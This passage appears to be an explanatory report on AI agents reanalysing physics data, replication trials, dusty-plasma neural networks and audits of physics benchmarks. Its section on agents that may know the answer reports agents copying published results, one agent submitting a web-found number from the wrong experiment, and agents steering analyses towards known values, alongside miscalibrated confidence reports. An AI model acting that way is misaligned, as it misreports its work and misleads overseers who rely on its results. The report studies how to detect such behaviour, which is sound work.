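| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Rate of Higgs decays to tau particles, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

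Eight of the agents' nine values lie within two combined uncertainties of the published values. This is impressive for ten hours of unsupervised work, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the agents' uncertainties were so large. For example, their Z mass counts as agreeing even though it is below the published value by eight times the published uncertainty. Moreno and colleagues warn about this for the Higgs result and the strength of the strong force, and the warning applies to most of the table.

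The Z width is the one clear failure. Physicists find the width from how quickly the number of Z bosons falls as the collision energy moves away from the peak. The agents did not fully correct for the share of collisions their selection missed at those energies, which made the width too small. Their value was 1.8% too low, but they reported an uncertainty of 0.5%. If they had proposed it as a revision, they would have been disputing the accepted value at 3.4 sigma, almost certainly wrongly.

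Since these were reanalyses, a fault in the ALEPH detector could have shifted both the old and the new values. Agreement between them therefore tested the agents' analysis much more than it tested the published numbers.

The agents revised their Higgs analysis after seeing its result. They first assumed that the largest background, from top quarks, was known to within 35%, and their first full result was 0.34 ± 1.20. They then replaced this assumption with a direct measurement of the background, and the result rose to 1.20 ± 1.13. The new method is better, and the agents noticed the problem themselves. But the first value was already compatible with the published one. If it had been 1.20, the agents might not have looked at the background again, which is the kind of bias that blind analysis is supposed to prevent.

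The agents' own test of how well the model fitted the data also had a fault, which made every fit look nearly perfect, with a probability of about 0.99. With a correct test, the main fit passed only narrowly, with a probability of 0.065.

Moreno and colleagues also repeated the Higgs analysis once with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. Given the same request and data, Fable 5 obtained a negative best value. The uncertainties are so large that the results are all compatible, but an overseer who had seen only one run would not have known how much the answer depended on the model.

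One of the ALEPH analyses measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how particles radiate inside a jet. Apparently nobody had measured it in electron-positron collisions before, so there was no published result to compare with. A reviewing agent found that the first draft wrongly ruled out several simulation programs because it treated related uncertainties too simply. The largest remaining uncertainty is hard to check, because only one set of simulated ALEPH collisions includes the full detector. Moreno and colleagues call the result a candidate for others to verify.

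They warn that agents can produce an analysis that looks correct but contains a subtle physics error, such as a selection rule that biases the measurement or a missing source of uncertainty. They consider this arguably more dangerous than no analysis, because it inspires unearned confidence. They examined the Higgs and Lund jet plane results more closely than the others, but did not check every result as thoroughly as they would for their own publications.

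### Trials of people and AI reproducing studies

The largest randomised trial of AI-led reproduction is already partly out of date. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves. Errors counted as major if they could affect the paper's claims.

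| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The trial took place in 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence about present systems, which can install software, run code and correct their own mistakes without a person passing files between them. AI-assisted teams also found fewer major errors. This result may be more likely to persist with newer systems if people checked less carefully when they had help, but the trial could not establish the reason.

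In a smaller trial of a newer system, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*) had five people reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. The participants worked alone in 25 sessions and with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in another 25. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the others did. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent needed no help after a person started it.

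The trial measured speed, not correctness. Its five participants also wrote the study, and stronger models have appeared since. It is therefore still unclear whether people working with current agents find more or fewer of a paper's serious errors.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents working without human help on 39 tasks that involved getting a paper's code to run and reading off a result. The best agent solved them all, and several others solved 97%. In repeated runs, agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an overseer with time to check one result in ten could not use it to choose which to check.

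Many tests of this kind use only studies whose results are known to hold up. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) also includes studies that did not replicate, and it requires agents to look for new data.

 Without such studies, an agent that reported success every time would get a perfect score.

### Wrong values in data collected from papers

Comparing a new result with the literature requires collecting the published values correctly, a task increasingly done by AI systems as well as people. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, describe a program that reads papers for Pockels coefficients, which express how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Such a program can lose a decimal point, confuse units or invent a number. Often it copies the right number but attaches it to the wrong material or crystal direction.

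Some errors produce physically impossible values, so a computer can find them without a second source. For example, a battery material can store at most nF/(3.6M) milliampere-hours of charge per gram, where n is the number of electrons each formula unit can take up, F is the charge of a mole of electrons in coulombs and M is the mass of a mole of the material in grams. For lithium iron phosphate, this limit is 96,485/(3.6 × 157.8), or about 170. A recorded value of 1,650 must be wrong, and probably lacks a decimal point. But this check would miss a value of 150 that should have been 160.

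An identity, which ties several quantities together exactly, can catch smaller errors. One that Manoj and colleagues mention is the Clapeyron equation for a boiling liquid,

dP/dT = L/(TΔv).

Here dP/dT is the rate at which the boiling pressure rises with temperature, L is the heat needed to boil a kilogram, T is the absolute temperature and Δv is the increase in volume per kilogram. For water at 100 °C, L is 2,257 kilojoules per kilogram, T is 373.15 kelvin and Δv is 1.672 cubic metres per kilogram. The equation gives 3.62 kilopascals per kelvin, which matches measured boiling pressures. If a program swapped two digits and stored L as 2,527, the equation would give 4.05, which is 12% too high. The mismatch would show that one of the four numbers is wrong, but finding out which would require another relation or source.

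Comparing values from different papers can also expose errors. Suppose five papers give 30, 31, 32, 33 and 320 for the same coefficient. The mean is 89 and the standard deviation is 129, so 320 is less than two standard deviations from the mean and looks acceptable. The median is 32 and the median distance from it is 1, so 320 is clearly an outlier. Manoj and colleagues use medians for this reason. The method fails if later papers copied a wrong value from an earlier one, and it can't be used for a material that only one paper describes.

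For such materials, they train a model on the rest of the data and look for values far from its predictions. A correct value for an exceptional material would also look suspicious, so a person should check the paper before rejecting the value.

In the program's latest run, its automatic checks stopped 402 of 816 values. Manoj and colleagues then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with values people had collected by hand, and found that 30 of the accepted values were defective. Simple further checks, mostly rules about which coefficients must be zero in a symmetrical crystal, caught 21 of the 30. In a separate test with known errors, all the methods together caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong.

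Without cleaning, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values in that test. A search for record-breaking materials would therefore have found mostly mistakes, and a search for measurements that contradict a law could easily have the same problem. But a filter based on the law would also hold back a genuine exception. The program records why it stopped each value, so people can still look at the values it held back.

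### When the agent may already know the answer

An agent can get a published value from its training data, a web search or the documents it receives. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that choosing a model trained before a paper appeared rules out only the first source. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tests, an agent that could not find its input data searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, a grader who checked only the answer would have recorded a success.

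Copying is easier to detect than an agent doing a real calculation and changing it until the result matches. People can do the same. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team that spent about 45 hours on a 1996 study found some definitions so unclear that they risked choosing whichever ones gave the published numbers. An AI system did about as well on the same study. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Kasirzadeh (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks and found no sign that memory was the main reason for their success, but subtle changes in the wording of a request could push them to search for an analysis that confirmed a given result.

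Matching a published value is weaker evidence that an agent's analysis is sound if the agent already knew the value. Suppose half of an agent's analyses are sound, and sound ones agree with the published value 95% of the time. If the agent does not know the value, a flawed analysis might agree 10% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability that the analysis is sound from 50% to 90%. If the agent knows the value and can adjust its work, flawed analyses might agree 60% of the time, and agreement raises the probability only to 61%.

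A mismatch can be more informative than a match. The agents that measured the Z width had access to ALEPH's papers but reported a value 3.4 combined uncertainties from ALEPH's, so they evidently had not just copied the published result.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, hid the published results from the agent repeating the analysis. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, one AI model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. Another agent received only the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write the analysis from scratch. The team searched the records for forbidden files and web pages, and checked the code for numbers the agent had typed in rather than calculated.

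Kohler and colleagues tested AI agents on 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, more than 85% of the recalculated coefficients had the right sign, and more than 70% fell within the published 95% confidence intervals. The signs are weak evidence, because an agent can often guess from the research question whether an effect is positive. The confidence intervals are a better test. But a correct analysis of the same data should give almost exactly the published number, so values outside the intervals indicate differences in method. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to incomplete descriptions in the papers and fewer to the agents.

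Blanking out tables does not remove what a model learned in training. One remedy is to test the model on papers that appeared after its training ended. Kohler and colleagues compared results on five papers from before the cutoff and five from after it, though a sample that small could reveal only a large difference. This remedy also does not work for the Z mass, which has been in textbooks for decades.

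For a famous value, researchers could secretly change the data instead. If they multiplied all the energies in the ALEPH data and simulations by 1.003, a sound analysis would give a Z mass of about 91.46 GeV, while an agent that steered its result towards the textbook value would give about 91.19 GeV. The gap would be easy to see because it is nearly seven times the uncertainty that Moreno and colleagues' agents reported. Researchers would also have to read the agent's code, because it might recognise the altered energies and "correct" them.

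If an agent passes such a test, people have reason to trust its analysis of similar data, including where it disagrees with a published value. Abram notes that the usual replication test would mark such a disagreement as a failure even if the agent had found a real error in the paper. Hiding the published value from the agent does not solve this problem or make the data more independent. If ALEPH had recorded every energy 0.3% too high, an agent that analyzed the data honestly, without knowing about the Z boson, would have reproduced the error.

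## Dusty plasma: a neural network contradicts a standard assumption

When AI agents repeated ALEPH's measurements, physicists could compare most of the results with published values. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues had no such values for their dusty plasma study, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (PNAS, 2025). They trained neural networks on the motion of plastic particles floating in a plasma, and concluded that a particle's charge does not grow with its size in the way physicists usually assume. The networks were small and only calculated forces. The four physicists, then all at Emory University in Atlanta, decided what to calculate and drew the conclusion.

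### Why the particles push each other unequally

A plasma is a gas in which some or all of the atoms have split into electrons and positive ions. A dusty plasma also contains solid particles, like the dust in Saturn's rings or the charged soot in wildfire smoke. Electrons move much faster than ions and hit the particles more often, so the particles become negatively charged. In the laboratory, each particle typically carries the charge of about 10,000 electrons.

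Emory's particles float a few millimetres above a negatively charged metal plate, where electric repulsion balances their weight. Ions stream past them towards the plate at more than two kilometres per second. Each particle deflects the ions, which gather just below it in a positively charged wake. If one particle floats higher than its neighbour, the higher particle's wake attracts the lower one. The lower particle's wake is too far down to have much effect on the higher particle, so the lower particle mainly repels it.

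The forces between the two particles are therefore non-reciprocal, meaning they are not equal and opposite. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system because the streaming ions carry the missing momentum.

### Where the power of 1/3 comes from

Physicists usually calculate a particle's charge with orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory. A particle collects electrons until its negative voltage repels enough of them that electrons and ions arrive at the same rate. In this theory, that voltage V depends on the plasma but not on the size of the particle. A sphere of diameter d at voltage V carries a charge

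q = 2πε₀dV,

where ε₀ is the electric constant. The charge is thus proportional to the diameter. The mass m is proportional to d³, so the charge should grow as m^(1/3). Emory's smallest particles were 8.0 micrometres wide and the largest 12.8. The largest were 1.6 times as wide and 4.1 times as heavy, so they should have carried 1.6 times the charge.

OML theory assumes that the plasma is uniform and that ions do not collide with gas atoms on their way to the particle. *Can electrostatic stresses affect charged water structures in weakly ionized plasmas?* (2025) adds that the particle should conduct electricity and be much smaller than the distance over which the ions screen its charge. A plastic sphere in a one-way stream of ions does not clearly meet these conditions.

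The assumption is hard to test near the plate because heavier particles float lower and charge changes steeply with height. In one of Emory's experiments, the force between two particles more than doubled over 0.2 millimetres. Earlier methods mostly used particles vibrating around their resting positions, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of height.

### Five experiments and three networks

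Emory's physicists needed particles that moved around a lot, so they put a magnet inside the plate, which made the ions swirl and drag the particles with them. A sheet of laser light swept through the chamber 200 times a second while a camera took about 40 pictures per sweep. The physicists used these pictures to reconstruct each particle's path in three dimensions.

They then assumed that each particle's horizontal acceleration aᵢ is

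aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + fᵢᵉⁿᵛ − γᵢvᵢ.

The first term adds up the forces from all the other particles, the second is the force from the surroundings, and the third is drag from the gas, proportional to the velocity vᵢ. All three are forces divided by the particle's mass.

A separate network calculated each term. The interaction network received the horizontal distance between two particles, their heights, and each particle's average height, a proxy for its size. The environment network received a particle's position and average height, and the drag network received only its average height. The physicists trained all three together until the sum of their outputs matched the measured accelerations.

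Calculating acceleration from measured positions is difficult because it magnifies small errors. When positions are recorded every 5 milliseconds, an error of 10 micrometres in a single position changes the calculated acceleration by 0.8 metres per second squared, roughly ten times the acceleration caused by a typical neighbouring particle half a millimetre away. The physicists therefore compared weighted averages over 0.08 seconds, which do not require differentiating the positions.

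They divided each recording into ten consecutive parts and trained ten versions of the model, each on nine parts, then tested it on the tenth. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared accelerations),

which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The last column of the table gives √(1 − R²), the typical error as a share of the typical acceleration.

| Particles | Gas pressure (pascals) | Typical vertical motion (millimetres) | R² on unseen data | Typical error |
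|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

In Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, one of the physicists says they can describe the forces with more than 99% accuracy. The fit is very good, but the 99% figure is a loose reading of R², since an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 10%.

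### Charges that depend on pressure

The networks reproduced the unequal forces that theorists had expected. When one of two similar particles floated 0.15 millimetres above the other, the force on one was about twice the force on the other at the shortest distance. When the height difference was 0.3 millimetres, the lower particle was attracted to the upper one.

To find the charges, the physicists used the networks to calculate the force between every pair of particles as if both were at the same height. They then fitted the standard formula for charges in a plasma,

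F = (qᵢqⱼ/4πε₀ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ).

Here ρ is the distance between the particles and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the surrounding plasma weakens the force. In one experiment, λ varied by almost a factor of three and was longer for large particles than for small ones, although physicists usually assume that it depends only on the plasma. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the wakes, which the formula leaves out, and note that a 2010 experiment had already found a similar increase. This result is therefore less surprising than the one about charge.

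They fitted the charges with q ∝ m^p and found values of p from 0.30 to 0.80, rising with gas pressure. At p = 0.30, a 12.8-micrometre particle carries 1.5 times the charge of an 8.0-micrometre one, close to the standard prediction of 1.6. At p = 0.80, it carries 3.1 times as much.

Three of the five experiments were at the same pressure, so the trend rests on only three pressures. The experiment at the highest pressure also had the least vertical motion, which could matter because the physicists compared all charges at a single height. In the 15-particle experiment, some particles were on average about 0.2 millimetres from that height. If some particles in the 18-particle experiment were equally far from it, that distance would be six times the typical vertical motion, and the network would have been extrapolating to heights those particles never reached. Repeating the measurement at high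 pressure with more vertical motion would show whether this affected the exponent.

The error bars would not reveal such a problem, because they come from the spread among ten versions of the model, any two of which shared most of their training data. Yu and colleagues state that the error bars do not account for any bias in the model.

### Why a good fit does not show that each force is right

R² measures only how well the three terms add up to the right total. If the interaction network overestimated a force and the environment network compensated for it, the score would not change.

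Such a trade-off can even be exact. Suppose the interaction network adds a false repulsion between every pair of N particles, equal to k times the distance between them. The extra accelerations on particle i add up to

kN(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is its horizontal position and r̄ the average position of all the particles. If r̄ stays at the centre of the chamber, this is simply an outward push proportional to the particle's distance from the centre. The environment network can cancel it with an equal inward push, and all the predicted accelerations stay the same. The fitted charges and screening lengths would still be wrong.

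In the experiments, r̄ probably varied somewhat, which makes an exact trade-off harder. Yu and colleagues knew about the general problem and gave the networks different inputs to make such confusion less likely. They also looked for a way to check the separate terms.

### Two estimates of each mass

As a check, the physicists inferred each particle's mass in two ways. One estimate used the interactions between particles. For this, they assumed that two particles at the same height exert equal and opposite forces, since neither is in the other's wake. Their accelerations are then inversely proportional to their masses. In one pair, the acceleration curves differed by a factor of 2.6, so one particle was 2.6 times as heavy as the other.

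For the drag estimate, they used Epstein's law, which describes the drag on a sphere in a thin gas. For these plastic spheres in argon it gives

γ = 12.2P/d,

with the pressure P in pascals, the diameter d in micrometres and γ per second. The drag network supplied γ, from which they calculated the diameter and then the mass, using the density of the plastic. The two estimates agreed well in all five experiments, and with the particle sizes known from optical microscopy.

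The two mass estimates are only partly independent. They rely on different forces and physical laws, so they would probably have disagreed if the networks had divided the total force wrongly. But both come from the same tracks and from networks trained together. If the camera's length scale were 5% too large, for instance, every charge would come out about 8% too large, but neither mass would change because the error cancels in both calculations.

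The interaction estimate also gives only the ratios between masses. The data would fit equally well if all the masses were divided by four and all the charges by two, so the physicists set the average mass of the largest particles to the manufacturer's figure, 1.65 nanograms. Only the drag estimate could therefore have differed from that figure.

The drag estimate also has a weakness. The number 12.2 corresponds to a drag factor of about 1.44, which applies if gas molecules bounce off the sphere in random directions. *Controlling the electric force on a dust particle during the afterglow* (2025) cites a measured value of 1.26 for spheres of the same plastic. That value would lower all of Emory's drag masses by about a third, and they would no longer match the manufacturer's figure. Either 1.44 is right for these particles or another error compensates for a wrong value. The exponent p would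 not change, because it depends only on how the particles compare with one another.

### Correct masses do not guarantee correct charges

The weakest step in Yu and colleagues' argument is the inference that because the masses are right, the charges probably are too. The interaction estimate uses the ratio of two accelerations, so an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out. If the calculated force between two large particles were 30% too strong in both directions, the ratio of their masses would still be correct, but their charges would be about 14% too large. An error of this kind that grew with particle size would produce a false exponent without affecting the mass check.

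Their simulation is better evidence. It had 15 particles that shared one screening length and whose charges followed the standard m^(1/3) rule. The same networks and fits, applied to the simulated tracks, recovered the masses and charges well, so the method does not produce false exponents in general. The simulation also showed that wakes alone can shorten the fitted screening length by 35%.

Like the time shift that OPERA's team added to simulated data, this tests only what the simulation includes. Each simulated wake lay a fixed distance below its particle and had a charge proportional to the particle's. If real wakes vary with particle size in some other way, part of that variation could appear in the fit as a difference in charge. Yu and colleagues reply that wakes hardly matter when particles are very close together. But the fitting range they give starts at 0.3 millimetres, not much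 less than typical screening lengths of 0.4 to 0.5 millimetres.

Yu and colleagues also say that the origin of the high exponents remains unclear. The obvious candidate is collisions between ions and gas atoms, which OML theory ignores and which become more frequent as pressure rises. But collisions should reduce the charge of large particles more than that of small ones, which would lower p below 1/3 rather than raise it. By contrast, when physicists corrected Millikan's value, they had a specific fault that explained the direction of the error.

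### No independent replication so far

As of December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have measured how charge depends on mass in this way, and nobody seems to have published a theory that explains the exponents. Emory University says the researchers verified their findings through experiments, but the checks in the paper rely on the original five experiments, the known particle sizes and the simulation. None of these checks involved measuring the charges by a different method.

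A follow-up paper from the same laboratory, *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that small clusters of particles occasionally break up in bursts of rapid motion. Simulations reproduced the bursts when the forces were non-reciprocal, but not when the particles were driven only by random noise. This supports the view that the particles exert unequal forces on each other, which physicists already expected. The study cannot test the new claim about charge, because the particles in each cluster were nearly identical.

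Howe, Matthews and colleagues at Auburn and Baylor universities are developing a different method, described in *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026). They start with a list of possible mathematical terms and look for an equation that fits the particles' motion with as few of those terms as possible. The equation is easier to read than a neural network. So far they have tried the method only on simulated pairs of particles that follow the standard formula, which means their results neither confirm nor contradict Emory's.

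Other theorists still use OML theory. *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath* (2026) uses it to calculate a charge of about 30,000 electrons for particles of a single size. Using it this way does not mean rejecting Emory's result, because the exponent matters only when particles differ in size.

In May 2026 the Emory team won the Cozzarelli Prize, which PNAS awards each year to six research teams, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize recognises the paper's contribution but adds no new measurement.

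### Laws that the networks could not revise

Emory's model could contradict the assumption about charge because the physicists had left the relation between charge and size open. But their equation of motion assumed Newton's second law, drag proportional to speed, and forces that act between pairs of particles. If the second law had failed, training would still have adjusted the forces to fit the accelerations, so no output of the model could have counted as evidence against that law.

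A false assumption built into a model may show up as a poor fit, but only if no other part of the model can compensate for it. For example, if the force among three nearby particles were not the sum of the forces between pairs, the networks might still reproduce some of it by distorting the pair forces.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) made a different choice in an earlier study, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A second program then searched for a simple formula that matched the forces the network had learned. It found Newton's law of gravitation, and the team also recovered the relative masses of the bodies.

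Lemos and colleagues had built the second and third laws of motion into their network. It calculated one force for each pair of bodies, applied it to one body, and applied the opposite force to the other. This is reasonable for planets, but in a dusty plasma it would have ruled out non-reciprocal forces. If the real accelerations of two particles of equal mass were 2 and 1, such a network could at best fit 1.5 to both.

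The data also partly contained the law of gravitation, because the positions came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to observations. Recovering Newton's law from them is a good test of the software but weak evidence that the method could find an unknown law.

It is even weaker evidence that the method could correct a known law. General relativity changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by roughly one part in ten million, while the best-fitting network had typical errors of around 20% in the accelerations. The formula search also favours simplicity, so it would have been unlikely to add such a tiny correction.

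Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that discovering a theory always requires some assumptions. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, point out that major theories also change the concepts they relate, as Newton's second law changed the meaning of force and mass. Emory's networks could not change concepts in this way, because the physicists had chosen all the quantities in advance.

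That choice took more than a year of weekly meetings, but it produced a short, explicit list of assumptions. An AI agent that designs its own analysis may choose different assumptions each time, and an overseer then has to find them in its code.

### Proving a law from accepted theory

Another way to check a proposed law is to prove that it follows from laws people already accept. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe two systems that do this, which some of them helped build. AI-Descartes first finds formulas that fit the data. A theorem prover then helps measure how far each formula's predictions are from those of a law that follows from the accepted theory. AI-Hilbert, which works with polynomials, uses data and theory together from the start. When it succeeds, it also supplies a proof that anyone can check.

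The standard rule for charge shows what such a proof looks like. Write the two assumptions behind it as q − cd = 0 and m − bd³ = 0, where c and b are the same for all particles. Then

bq³ − c³m = b(q² + cqd + c²d²)(q − cd) − c³(m − bd³).

Both assumptions make the right-hand side zero, so bq³ = c³m, and q is proportional to m^(1/3). This result does not contain the diameter, which may not have been measured. A reader can check the proof just by multiplying out the brackets, without trusting the system that found it.

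Suppose that p is really 0.80, so that q⁵ is proportional to m⁴. This law can't be derived from the assumptions, which allow only the 1/3 rule. A system that accepted only laws it could derive would therefore reject the revision and approve the 1/3 rule, which Emory's data contradict. It would also reject any other correct revision that conflicts with the theory it starts from.

A proof also cannot show that its assumptions are true. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of the astronomer Walter Adams, who claimed in 1924 to have confirmed a prediction of general relativity, although both his measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed. They add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

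Derivation can still help find which assumptions conflict with the data. AI-Descartes can compare rival sets of assumptions and pick the one that agrees best with the data. In the dusty plasma case, the obvious assumption to drop is that all particles have the same voltage. If the formula for a sphere's charge still holds, p = 0.80 means a 12.8-micrometre particle has 1.9 times the voltage of an 8.0-micrometre one. At p = 0.30, the larger particle's voltage would be about 5% lower than the smaller one's. A theory that supports Emory's revision would have to explain why raising the pressure from 0.75 to 1.20 pascals changes the voltage ratio that much.

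## Physics test answers that AI showed to be wrong

Nobody can yet say whether Emory's neural networks are right. In September and October 2026, two teams of physicists reported cases in which people could settle a disagreement between an AI system and the accepted answer. Both teams were studying tests of how well AI systems solve physics problems. They found that many AI answers graded as wrong were correct, and that many of the questions were faulty.

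### The Yale audit

A physics test for AI systems usually has a reference answer for each question, which an automatic grader compares with the system's answer. In mid-2026 the scores were still modest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 47% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, and 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) explains that these scores seemed plausible because the hardest part of physics is often deciding what to calculate. But physicists who used the models in their own work had a much better impression of the models.

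In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale University, had physicists check six tests, each working in their own area of expertise. The physicists gave each case one of three labels. Two of these were "model error", where the question and reference answer are sound and the model is wrong, and "grader error", where the model's answer is correct but the grader marked it wrong. In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the grader gave no credit because it compared how the formulas were written.

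The remaining label covers faulty questions, including those with a wrong reference answer. One question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and listed three possible times, but gave neither the distance nor the speed.

The table shows the labels and the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol. Scores are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Faulty questions | Grader errors | Model errors |
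|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics part | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were the model's fault, but this total combines two kinds of count. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and on CritPt, the auditors reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed, so some of the 51 faulty questions there had not lowered its score. On the other four tests, they reviewed only answers that the grader had rejected, so those results show more clearly why the model lost marks. Of the 250 rejections, the auditors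 attributed 143 to faulty questions, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model.

Auditors labeled a question faulty whenever the question or its reference answer was defective. A question without enough information may have no right answer, so the model was not necessarily right all 238 times.

### A faulty reference answer, worked through

One question in HLE describes two observers looking at four distant stars. The first sees the same angle between every pair of stars. The second, who is moving relative to the first, sees a 90-degree angle between stars 1 and 2, and a 135-degree angle between star 3 and each of those two. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4.

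Motion changes both the apparent directions of the stars and the frequencies of their light. But according to special relativity, all observers agree on the quantity

ωᵢωⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ),

where ωᵢ and ωⱼ are the frequencies of the light from two stars and θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. Multiplying and dividing four such quantities gives

X = (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)].

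Each star appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the frequencies cancel and both observers must find the same X. For the first observer, all the angles are equal, so X is 1. For the second, 1 − cos θ₁₂ is 1, because the cosine of a right angle is zero, and 1 − cos θ₂₃ is 1 + √2/2. The ratio in the question is therefore 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer, but the reference answer was −√2. The auditor found that the reference solution reached the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line. Even someone who cannot follow the derivation can see that −√2 is impossible, because a cosine is never larger than 1 and so neither part of the ratio can be negative.

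### Why the corrected scores are hard to compare

On HLE, the score rose almost entirely because the team removed questions. The model answered 47.28% of 202 questions correctly before the audit (about 96) and 78.66% of 116 afterwards (about 91). The model had failed all 86 removed questions in a separate run, and removing any 86 questions that it usually failed would have raised the score about as much. The evidence that the test was at fault therefore comes from what the auditors found in those questions, not from the higher score.

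CMT-Benchmark allows the fairest comparison of scores before and after the corrections, because Ansari and colleagues kept the same grader. For PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, they changed the grader as well as the set of questions. In CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and removed the other one. The model went from about 30 correct answers out of 50 to about 43 out of 49.

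The CritPt result is more puzzling. Its official reference answers are secret, so the auditors derived their own for 56 of the 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% on those 56, even before the auditors repaired any of the wording. Its official score on all 70 was 32.3%, or about 23 correct answers. Even if all of these were among the 56, the model would have scored only about 40% on them, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. The rest must come from the reference answers, the grader or the test conditions, and the auditors could not tell which without the official answers. A separate audit by Anthropic supports their general conclusion. Its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after experts had corrected 31 of the problem statements.

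### TheoPhysEval: experts correct their own solutions

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came from physicists who had solved them but had not published the solutions. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a detail. One problem was to redo a published calculation about a type of black hole in four dimensions instead of five. Working out the new result took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems reused the five-dimensional formulas. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the team asked for numbers that would be hard to guess.

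*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the physicist Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, as saying that GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the "late eighties". Kagan-Kans reports that the team gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and pointed to specific errors.

The team then went back to the physicists who had supplied the solutions, and they rechecked their work and found subtle errors deep in the calculations. Whenever an expert corrected a solution, Astra's original answer turned out to be right. Its score rose from about 88% to 98%, or 49 out of 50, which means that about five of the fifty expert solutions had been wrong. Andreas Karch, who now has Astra recheck his old papers, wrote one of the incorrect solutions.

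The problem that Astra failed required an equation that would produce a given curve. No other system solved it either, and the intended solution relied partly on a play on words in the question.

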